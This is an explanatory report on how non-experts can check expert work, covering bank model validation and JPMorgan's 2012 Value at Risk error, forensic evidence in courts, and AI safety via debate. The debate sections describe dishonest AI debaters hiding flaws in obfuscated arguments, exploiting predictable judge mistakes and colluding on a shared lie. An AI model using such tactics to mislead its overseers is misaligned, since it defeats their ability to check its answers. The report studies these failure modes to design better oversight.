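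When the agencies changed "informed parties" to "experts", they moved towards the view that expertise cannot be replaced. A careful generalist can become informed if the developer provides good documentation, but nobody would call that person an expert. The move is fairly small, because the 2011 regulators already thought that validators might need a high level of technical expertise. The agencies also still require independence and standing, so they have not accepted that expertise is enough. However, they removed the passages on pay, culture and the one-sidedness of users, which had explained why an expert might see a fault and keep quiet. The only remaining text on motives is a brief remark that developers and validators may have misaligned incentives.

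The clause on structure changes less than it appears to, since the 2011 text also put outcomes ahead of reporting lines. The clause on enforcement probably matters more, because some of a validator's influence inside a bank depends on what examiners might do. A validator who warns a trading desk that examiners would object to a shortcut is now less persuasive. Guidance never had the force of law, however, as the agencies said in a formal rule in 2021. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from poor model management, as the consultancy Protiviti (2026) tells its clients.

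The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance, calling them novel and rapidly evolving, and told banks to decide on suitable controls themselves. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications therefore has no official account of what effective challenge would involve. The agencies also excluded simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets. Regulators had warned in 2011 that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk, and JPMorgan's experience the following year supported that warning.

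### How JPMorgan approved its model

The old guidance had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan approved the Value at Risk model involved in its 2012 loss. This account comes mainly from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which is based on emails, recorded calls, interviews and the bank's own task force report.

The model served the Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits. Traders in its London office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which gain or lose value as borrowers' credit changes. Value at Risk was supposed to be a daily loss that the unit would exceed on only about five trading days in a hundred. The limit on this figure was $95 million for the unit and $125 million for the whole bank.

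In 2011 the bank told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The direct way was to hold fewer or safer assets, but Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, preferred to do much of it by changing the models. In a December email he planned to cut $13 billion, $7 billion of it through new risk models. He had already asked Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst who worked with the traders, to build a new Value at Risk (VaR) model. Hagan had never designed a VaR model before. He adapted this one in about two months from a similar model he was working on, and later told investigators he had felt rushed. Bank policy allowed a business unit's own employee to design its risk model, though this was somewhat unusual.

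The traders had evidence that the old method was too pessimistic. Hagan pointed out that the bank's losses should have exceeded the Value at Risk figure on at least five days in a hundred, but had not exceeded it once in the previous year. If each day were independent, the chance of that in 250 trading days would be 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million. Market days are not independent, since calm days tend to cluster, but the result was still a good reason to re-examine the model. Regulators expected users to find this kind of fault. Nobody on the desk had a comparable motive to ask whether the replacement was too optimistic.

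In January 2012 the traders bought so many derivatives that the unit exceeded its limit, and the whole bank exceeded its own limit for four days. Staff told senior managers that a new model was coming and would cut the unit's figure by 44%. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. That day Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

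Those friends belonged to the Model Review Group, the part of the bank's risk division that had to approve the model. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes the group as independent. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months and investigated any differences, but this time the reviewers did not compare the two sets of results. They did only limited back-testing, comparing the model's forecasts with actual gains and losses, because the unit lacked the data for more.

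The reviewers objected that Hagan ran the model by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets, which they called "error prone", and asked the unit to automate the process. According to *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013), they also objected that the model gave hard-to-trade positions the same price from one day to the next, which made those positions look steadier than they were. The group still approved the model on 30 January, with an action plan for the repairs but no deadlines. The unit never finished the repairs, and neither the reviewers nor the unit's risk staff checked whether it had automated the process. The model also included a component that the group had never tested or approved.

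For 27 January, the first day the new model covered, the unit's Value at Risk was $66 million under that model and $132 million under the old one. Staff had recommended lowering the unit's limit to $70 million to match the new scale, but managers left it at $95 million. Because the new model roughly halved the figure, keeping the limit unchanged was like raising it to about $190 million under the old model. The traders used the extra capacity to expand the portfolio, whose net notional value (the face value of its contracts after offsetting opposite positions) rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. By 6 April, Value at Risk would have been $192 million under the old model, twice the limit, but it was $68 million under the new one.

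JPMorgan also gave investors the lower number. In April it reported the unit's average Value at Risk for the first quarter as $67 million, and in May it revised the figure to $129 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR*. The bank withdrew the model the same month. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion over the year.

After the losses, the Model Review Group looked again and found the faulty formula. Hagan had meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice the average, so every change came out half as large as intended. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the result should have been 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 4.8%. The bank's task force thought the error had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility, which lowered the Value at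 Risk. The new method also differed from the old one in other ways, which may explain part of the drop.

### Which step failed

At JPMorgan all three steps of effective challenge failed to some degree, but noticing was not the weakest. The reviewers missed the unapproved component and the error in the formula, although professional model validators know the difference between a sum and an average. They had skipped the comparison that would have shown them where to look. Staff also kept changing the formulas and code after the approval, so even a thorough review in January could not have shown that the spreadsheet was sound in April.

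Staff had forecast the size of the fall in emails to the top of the bank and sent copies of internal emails about the new model to the OCC, which asked no questions at the time. A reader of those emails needed little mathematics to ask why changing how a portfolio's risk was measured should make the portfolio 44% safer. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that the Model Review Group had asked this. The bank's task force reported that some risk managers in the unit did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices. It also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the traders, and may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

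The objection to the spreadsheets is the clearest evidence for the view that authority decides. The reviewers correctly identified a weakness and recorded it, but the bank used the model anyway. They could formally have withheld approval until the unit automated the process. But the unit had broken its limit, senior managers expected the new model by the end of the month, and a promise to fix the problem later was enough for the model to go ahead. Under the 2026 guidance, the traders might have called this an urgent business need, though the bank would still have had to consider controls such as limits on the model's use.

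Managers ignored another warning a month later. The bank also calculated a comprehensive risk measure, an estimate of how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. At the end of February this came to $6.3 billion. The unit's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage". He later said he meant they were unreliable, and he did ask the bank's modelling group to account for them. The figure was very close to the eventual loss, which must be partly luck, since it described a worst case and was not a forecast. It was reasonable to doubt the measure, because it was new and technical problems had stopped the bank from calculating it for five weeks. But staff doubted the measures that showed high risk much more than the one that showed low risk.

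Kwak, a law professor, makes the same point about the formula. If the mistake had doubled the volatility estimate, the traders would have hit their limit sooner, and the analysts would have gone through the model until they found out why. Because it lowered the estimate, nobody who stood to gain from a correction was looking. He concludes that banks' Value at Risk figures will be systematically too low. The Senate subcommittee addressed this bias directly when it recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers reported risk. A reviewer needs no special expertise to see when such a rule applies.

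The bank drew a lesson similar to the regulators'. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a board committee recommended making clear to management what the board expected of the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff. It also recommended giving the board's risk committee a say in the chief risk officer's hiring, firing and pay.

All this evidence comes from one case, which investigators studied because it ended in disaster. Banks may also rush the approval of many models that turn out to be harmless, but those approvals don't lead to Senate reports. The case shows convincingly that a formally independent group of experts can approve a model whose faults it has recorded, but not how often that happens or how much a stronger reporting line would have helped.

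### Judges who had been told

Trial judges are a useful test of this view because, unlike JPMorgan's reviewers, they are independent of both sides and their rulings are binding. They often lack the ability to find a flaw in a scientific method, but in criminal cases two expert committees have made up for much of that.

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by a National Academy of Sciences committee, concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently connect evidence to a specific person or source with a high degree of certainty. It called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem. It recommended taking public crime laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors, which is the same argument the bankers make for separating reviewers from the business. It also recommended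 an independent federal institute for forensic science, which Congress never created.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) was more specific in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It asked whether researchers had tested examiners on samples with known answers and measured how often the examiners were wrong. Fingerprint comparison passed, although the council warned that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. Firearms comparison, in which an examiner matches marks on a bullet or cartridge case to a gun, did not yet pass, because only one study had a suitable design. Bite-mark comparison was far from passing. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the council's recommendations on admissibility, and prosecutors kept offering the evidence.

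Judges mostly went on admitting the evidence. In *The Myth of the Reliability Test* (2018), Brandon Garrett and Chris Fabricant collected 229 state criminal cases, from before and after the 2009 report, in which a court at least mentioned the reliability requirement in its version of Rule 702. When judges did discuss reliability, they almost always let the evidence in, usually because earlier courts had done so or because the expert had good qualifications. Published opinions overrepresent appeals by people a jury has already convicted, so the true rate of admission at trial may be somewhat lower. Still, there is little sign of a change after 2009.

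Some judges have since restricted what examiners may claim. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), for example, Maryland's highest court ruled by four votes to three that a trial judge should not have let a firearms examiner testify, without qualification, that bullets from a crime scene came from the defendant's gun. The majority relied heavily on the scientific criticism that had built up since 2009. So a court can act on an outside warning, but in this case it took more than a decade.

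Federal courts exclude experts much more readily in civil cases than in criminal ones. In *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000), the law professor D. Michael Risinger compared federal cases from the first years after *Daubert*. Of 67 appeals in which a criminal defendant had challenged the prosecution's expert, the prosecution won 61. In civil trial courts, defendants who challenged the other side's expert won about two-thirds of the time. Comparing appeals with trial court rulings exaggerates the contrast, because appeal courts generally defer to the trial judge. But even a much smaller difference would need explaining, since the same federal judges hear both kinds of case under the same rule.

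A general lack of scientific knowledge cannot explain the difference between civil and criminal cases, since a judge understands error rates equally well in both. Motive is an obvious possible explanation, because excluding a weak toxicologist ends a lawsuit about money, while excluding a firearms examiner may free someone the judge believes is a murderer. Precedent matters too, because courts had accepted fingerprints and firearms comparison for decades, and a judge who departs from that invites an appeal. Another explanation is that a drug company can pay scientists to critique the other side's study, and a public defender often cannot. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, but none of them depends much on the judge's expertise or formal power.

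This evidence supports the view's claim about motive but counts against the idea that authority and independence are sufficient. The scientists on the two committees had the knowledge but could only advise. The judges, who had the power, had to choose between the committees and the many practitioners who said the committees were wrong, the problem Brewer thought no layperson could solve. At JPMorgan, at least one group had both the knowledge and the formal power to refuse.

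### Inspectors from outside

An outside supervisor has more independence than any employee and can order a bank to change its models. The European Central Bank (ECB) did this on a large scale between 2016 and 2021, in its Targeted Review of Internal Models. In 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks, its teams examined the models the banks used to calculate their capital requirements and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. The resulting corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12%.

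All of these banks had their own validators, so the result suggests that inside reviewers missed or let pass many faults that made risk look lower. Other research makes the second possibility more plausible. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that the default probabilities banks reported to regulators for German loans were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans made under this model-based system, so they seem to have known that the loans were risky. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different US banks' risk estimates for the same loans. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from looking safe, tended to give lower estimates. Errors caused by incompetence alone would go in both directions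 and should not depend on who profits from them.

The ECB's totals measure how much the inspectors changed, not whether they were right. Inspectors have one-sided motives too, because the public blames a supervisor when a bank collapses and hardly ever when a bank holds more capital than it needs. Inspectors who corrected real faults could have produced the increase of €275 billion, but so could inspectors who were too cautious. Telling the two apart would require comparing the old and new estimates with later defaults, preferably at banks the ECB had chosen at random.

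*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2021), by Andrea Passalacqua and colleagues, studies Italian banks, which the Bank of Italy selected for on-site inspection partly at random. After an inspection, banks reclassified more of their loans as non-performing than similar banks that were not inspected. Loan officers presumably already knew which of their borrowers had stopped paying, so outside authority seems to have got them to admit what they knew. Judging a loan is easier than judging a risk model, though, and an inspector who can identify a bad loan may still not recognise a bad assumption about how defaults cluster.

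### Power without knowledge

The main objection to this view is that a reviewer with enough authority can force the author to make sound work worse. The invented reviewer in the first table of this report flagged 24 of 40 faulty reports and 32 of 160 sound ones. Suppose the author is honest and knows the subject well enough to accept 80% of the correct objections and only 20% of the mistaken ones. The author then corrects about 19 faulty reports and spoils about 6 sound ones. If the reviewer's objections are binding, the author corrects 24 and spoils 32, which is about 5 more corrections and 26 more mistakes.

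The results are different if the author is self-interested and accepts only 10% of objections, whether right or wrong. Review without authority then corrects about 2 faults and spoils about 3 sound reports. Binding authority would correct 22 more faults and spoil 29 more sound reports, which may well be worth it if a missed fault can cost $6 billion. How much power to give a reviewer therefore depends on how far the organisation can trust the author to judge objections fairly, as well as on how often the reviewer is right.

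The Florida judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment had full authority, but their rulings hardly distinguished sound studies from flawed ones. More independence would not have helped them. Defenders of the bank doctrine can fairly reply that it has always included competence, so this objection applies only to people who would put authority first. But a bank can quickly give a validation team a veto, while hiring people who can use it well may take years.

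A milder form of authority, the power to delay work and demand an answer without dictating it, avoids some of the danger. The 2011 regulators wanted banks to forbid or tightly restrict the use of a model with significant deficiencies until someone addressed them. A mistaken objection then usually just delays the work, and the author still makes the correction. At JPMorgan a delay would probably have been enough. An OCC official told the Senate investigators that, if the bank had not hurried the approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk in January. Delay does more harm when the work is urgent and sound, and a reviewer who can delay it indefinitely effectively has a veto.

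Large US banks have followed this doctrine for fifteen years, but it has had little experimental testing. The regulators based both versions on supervisory experience and comments from the industry. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the factories no longer chose and paid them and accuracy affected their pay, but no comparable trial of bank validators seems to exist. One would not be hard to design. A bank could plant the same formula error in copies of a risk model and send them to validators of similar skill. Some would report to the trading business and others to the board, and some in each group would have the power to stop the model's use. The bank could then count how many validators found the error, how many reported it and how many managers fixed it, to see which of the three steps authority improves.

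## The view that opposing experts can inform a lay judge

Defenders of adversarial procedure think a judge who knows little about a subject can still reach the right answer if opposing experts check each other's evidence. If JPMorgan's spreadsheet had been evidence in a lawsuit, for example, the other side would have hired an expert to look for the mistake. The judge needs two experts of similar skill who each want the other to lose, because they can find flaws the judge would miss and have a reason to point them out. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw, which is much easier than finding it.

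Common-law courts have long relied on this idea. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination the greatest engine ever invented for discovering truth. In *Daubert*, Justice Blackmun wrote that vigorous cross-examination and contrary evidence are the traditional ways to attack weak but admissible testimony, in response to the worry that bad science would overwhelm jurors. Meixner and Diamond's study of trial judges' opinions gives this view some support, because lawyers' briefs may have alerted the judges to the flaws discussed in those opinions.

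Brewer would reply that a second expert only gives the layperson another set of claims to take on trust. Whether he is right depends on whether the experts' argument reaches a point the layperson can check. In a trial, that depends largely on the lawyers. AI researchers have tried to write rules that guarantee the argument reaches such a point.

### From cross-examination to AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them compete in a zero-sum debate before a human judge, who decides which one said the most true and useful things. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the researchers said only experiments could settle.

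"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this view with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, this one exchange is evidence about the arguments the judge did not hear, because a debater with a better objection to Bali would have used it. In the same way, an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves at Go can still see who won.

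Irving and colleagues thought legal argument a useful analogy, but their debate rules differ from a court's in two ways. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, however many others there are. Without that rule the judge would have to follow every line of argument, but a human judge may find it unnatural to reject a case that still seems mostly convincing.

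The paper includes a theorem in which a simple computer program replaces the human judge. The program can run for only a reasonable number of steps, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, it can answer questions that are quick to solve. If one expert gives it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. With two opposing debaters, it can settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. This class of problems, called PSPACE, includes working out which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. A written proof would generally have to cover every possible reply, but two debaters can play the game while the judge checks the rules and counts the score.

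The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always makes the best possible statement, however much computing it takes to find, and the judge never misapplies the rules. Irving and colleagues therefore called the result an analogy and said that people would have to test whether real judges and AI systems come close enough to optimal play.

Real debaters can also be vague and decide later what they meant. To address this, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) proposes a form of cross-examination in which a copy of the AI debater is saved whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it must either commit to the details or risk contradicting the original. In theory, this extends debate to questions whose supporting argument is astronomically long, provided a person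 could understand each step.

### A million-step calculation

A version of the halving method in *AI safety via debate* shows how a short exchange can settle a dispute over a long calculation. Suppose two experts add up the same 1,048,576 (2²⁰) transactions and get different totals. The judge has no time to repeat the work but can do any single addition.

The judge asks both experts for the running total at the halfway point. If their answers differ, they must have diverged in the first half. If the answers match, the judge looks in the second half. The judge then asks for the total at the midpoint of whichever half contains the divergence, and so on. The table shows what happens if one expert made a mistake at step 700,000.

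| Round | Step the judge asks about | The experts' totals | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Same | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Different | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Same | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | Different | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Same | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the experts agree on the total after step 699,999 but not after step 700,000. The judge then needs to add only one transaction to the agreed total to see who is right. A calculation about a thousand times longer would need only ten more rounds. A dishonest expert who tells the truth at some midpoints will still be caught, because each true answer moves the dispute into the half that contains the lie.

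Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. In their version, one debater writes down the result of every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. If the calculation is a circuit of 2²⁰ simple logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more to check it. More generally, they proved that for any problem a debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size. They too assumed all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

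The halving method works only under conditions that many real disputes do not meet:

- The judge must be able to check each step separately.
- The experts must make exact claims about the intermediate results. If they could say "roughly four million", the judge could not tell whether they agreed. Chance causes a similar problem. In a simulation with random events, Irving and colleagues pointed out, a dishonest debater could choose the luck so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is wildly improbable.
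- At least one expert must be honest and able to do the whole calculation. The final check shows only that the loser made a mistake, and the winner's total may be wrong as well.

This method would have worked well for the faulty formula at JPMorgan, because a layperson can see whether a formula divides by a sum or an average once somebody points to the cell. It would not have suited *Joiner*, because the electrician's experts relied on many studies together. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise such evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They were confident this would work if the judge could simply add up the considerations, but were unsure otherwise.

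### Flaws that neither side can find

In the account example, the honest expert can find the mistake by doing the sums. But when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

To defend a false answer, a debater can pick a supporting claim that sounds sensible and has about an even chance of being true. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then supports each new claim in the same way. Soon the argument contains many plausible claims, some of them false, and even the debater does not know which.

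Barnes and Christiano gave a simplified example involving RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An honest debater can show that it has prime factors smaller than itself by using a standard test and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say reliably which. The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that some step must be wrong without saying which.

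They doubted that this particular trick would fool anyone, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. In their physics debates, though, they could not find a feature that distinguished the obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Checking steps at random helps little. If one step in 10,000 is false, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding it.

The 2018 theorem does not cover this case, because an all-powerful debater would find the flaw. Real experts have limits, and Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often justified in being confident of an answer they could not prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. They may rely on concepts that took years to learn, or on having seen many similar cases. AI systems may have the same difficulty. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI system's reasoning may be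 short while the version a person could check is too long for it to write out. This is close to Hardwig's point that a layperson cannot take over an expert's reasons.

### Three ways to limit obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater writes out its complete reasoning in steps that a person could judge, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge considers only that step. The honest side can then win with a feasible amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task. If an AI system drafts a long contract, for example, a human rater might need to read only a few sentences of it.

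The protocol is doubly efficient because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. But it requires a complete argument that careful people could check with enough time, and experts may be unable to write one. For software, a debater would have to document why every piece of the code works before anybody questioned it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol meant to keep the short, selective kind of debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability and does not have to say which is false. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, she cannot reliably show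 that any of Bob's figures is wrong, and on average she loses. In the RSA example, Bob might give each of the two dishonest claims a probability of one half, and Alice could not correct him without knowing something about the factors.

The researchers proved that an honest Alice can always win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely change the probability of the conclusion. Many sound arguments are not stable. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent steps are all right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 90% chance. At 99% per step, that falls to about 37%. Few human judges could tell 99% from 99.9%. An honest Alice may lose if her only argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects some true claims as well as guarding against false ones.

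It is not yet clear how many important questions have stable arguments. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplified the method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, Alice says which of her smaller claims are true, and Bob can either object that the conclusion is too sensitive to a few errors or pick a claim to examine. Their example is a modelling assumption that the judge would accept if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even if Bob has no idea which papers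 are bad, he has about a one in four chance of picking a false claim at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers are correct and support the assumption, a single false claim could overturn the result, and Bob can win by pointing this out.

Each paper may depend on further claims, and the chance of catching a lie shrinks with every level. With three levels and a 1 in 4 chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice. About 190 repetitions would raise that to 95%. That is a lot of debates, but a full check would cover 970,299 claims if each claim divided into 99 others.

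Li and colleagues also strengthened the guarantee. In the 2025 protocol, Bob wins on average over many questions, and his winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what Alice does. In their new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. They also proved that, for arguments of this kind, no protocol can need substantially fewer checks if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers.

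These results describe two situations in which debate should work. In the first, the honest side can find the flaw by doing the work, as with the account. In the second, the false conclusion needs so many false claims that random checking soon finds one, as with the 99 papers. Neither situation applies when an argument is long and fragile and neither expert can check it, so the judge then has no good reason to trust the winner.

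### When both experts are wrong

All these methods begin with a disagreement between the experts. If both experts give the same wrong total for the account, the judge has nothing to investigate. The same happens in court if each side hires a firearms examiner and both trust their field's standard method.

Experts might also collude, which is partly why Irving and colleagues made debate a contest with one winner. If a judge rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, both could do well by telling the same consistent lie.

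The debaters also have to be fairly evenly matched, because a much stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. For AI systems, the easy solution is to use two copies of one model. The copies are equally strong but probably share many blind spots, which may make them more likely to make the same errors.

### Judges whom a debater can exploit

The theory assumes that the judge is right about the last small step. Occasional random mistakes do limited damage, because other judges or repeated debates can correct them. Predictable mistakes are much worse. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one in every thousand kinds of step. A million-step calculation may then contain about a thousand places where the judge would miss an error. A dishonest debater who knows these places can put the false step in one of them and win every time, even though the judge is 99.9% accurate on average.

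Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They thought debate would work if judges were above some level of ability and might not if they were below it, but they did not know whether people were above it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes a similar idea to Irving and Askell, who argued in 2019 that debate helps only judges with a minimum level of ability. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports experiments with human judges on the danger of bias.

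Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed rating a debate's design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This standard is sensible because debaters who train to win will look for whatever persuades. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata addressed this problem in 2026, calling it judge hacking. Carro and colleagues describe them as arguing that a judge should be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer the argument towards, and that a diverse jury might help.

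The case for juries goes back to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more accurate than one juror. Five jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict about 84% of the time. But if a debater has found an argument that misleads most people, so that each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than a single juror.

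Jurors also tend to make the same mistakes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on measuring how far voters influence one another, warns that correlated errors can erode or even reverse the advantage of a majority. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for the effect. With *K* jurors whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the panel's error is the variance for one juror multiplied by

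*[1 + (K − 1)r] ÷ K*

With five independent jurors the result is 0.2, but with a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.6, and adding more jurors cannot bring it below 0.5. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds, or AI judges from different developers, should lower the correlation but would not reduce a bias that all the jurors share.

### Looking for the disagreement together

If debate rewards persuasion and weak judges are easy to persuade, one response is to have the experts cooperate instead of compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties settle a dispute but does not rule on it. Two AI models that have given different answers work together to find the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question that their disagreement depends on. After each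 exchange, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and the judge then decides using the record of the discussion.

English civil courts can already order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on, and why.

Like the halving method, joint resolution reduces a dispute to one point, but it relies on both experts wanting to find that point, whereas the halving method's rules force a liar towards it. Jiang and colleagues assume generally reliable models, and say that a fundamentally dishonest one would defeat both their method and debate. They proved that a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with joint resolution as with debate if both experts are reasonably well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right.

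The danger is the so-called agreement trap, in which the expert who was right gives way and both settle on the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of two experts is right at the start and that a judge who hears them debate picks the right one 60% of the time. With joint resolution, the experts agree on the right answer in 60% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 15%, and still disagree in 25%. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on and is right in 60% of the remaining disputes, the judge's total accuracy is 60% + (60% × 25%) = 75%, compared with 60% for debate. But if the experts agree on the right answer in only 40% of cases and on the wrong one in 35%, the total falls to 55%, and debate is better. The judge in this example defers to the experts whenever they agree, so most of the accuracy has to come from them.

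## The view that the expert must make the work checkable

Debate needs a second expert who is about as good as the first and disagrees with the answer, but many reviewers have only one expert and one piece of work. People who favour checkable work would require that expert to present the work in a form that a less able person can test.

Supporters of this view point out that checking is sometimes far easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633. The reviewer gets this advantage only if the author provides the factors. If the author says only that 8,633 is not prime, the reviewer has as much work as before. Similarly, Hagan could have given JPMorgan's reviewers a hand-worked example of each formula to compare with the spreadsheet's result, and even a clerk could then have seen that one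 was about twice the other.

A check like multiplication tests the work itself, so it gives the same result whoever the author is. Credentials, fluent writing and length often accompany good work, but a wrong answer can have them too, and AI systems can produce fluent, detailed text about almost anything. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI explanations made people faster but also led them to accept persuasive wrong answers. An AI system's explanation also may not describe how the system reached its answer, so Zhang and colleagues ask whether a person can test the explanation's claims without knowing what went on inside the model.

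### Arithmetic that published papers fail

Suppose a psychology paper reports that 28 people rated something on a whole-number scale and that their mean rating was 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. If the total is 145, the mean rounds to 5.18, and if it is 146, the mean rounds to 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so even a reader who knows no psychology can tell that at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

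Nick Brown and James Heathers published this check in 2017 as the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. It works only if the data are whole numbers and the reader knows how many there were, and only for small enough samples. When means are reported to two decimal places, 28 ratings can produce only 28 of the 100 possible endings, so a mean with random decimals would fail 72% of the time. With 100 or more ratings, every ending is possible, so the test cannot detect errors.

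These conditions are easy to get wrong. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the other 27 could have a mean of 5.19, because 140 ÷ 27 is about 5.185. If each person's score was the average of four questions, there were 112 ratings, and 5.19 is also possible. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) discusses misuses of the test in journal debates and on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Even when the test is applied correctly, a failure does not show which figure is wrong or whether anyone cheated.

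Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and found 71 that they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean, and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Apparently none of the journals' reviewers had checked the means, although they presumably knew the subject and could certainly do the division required.

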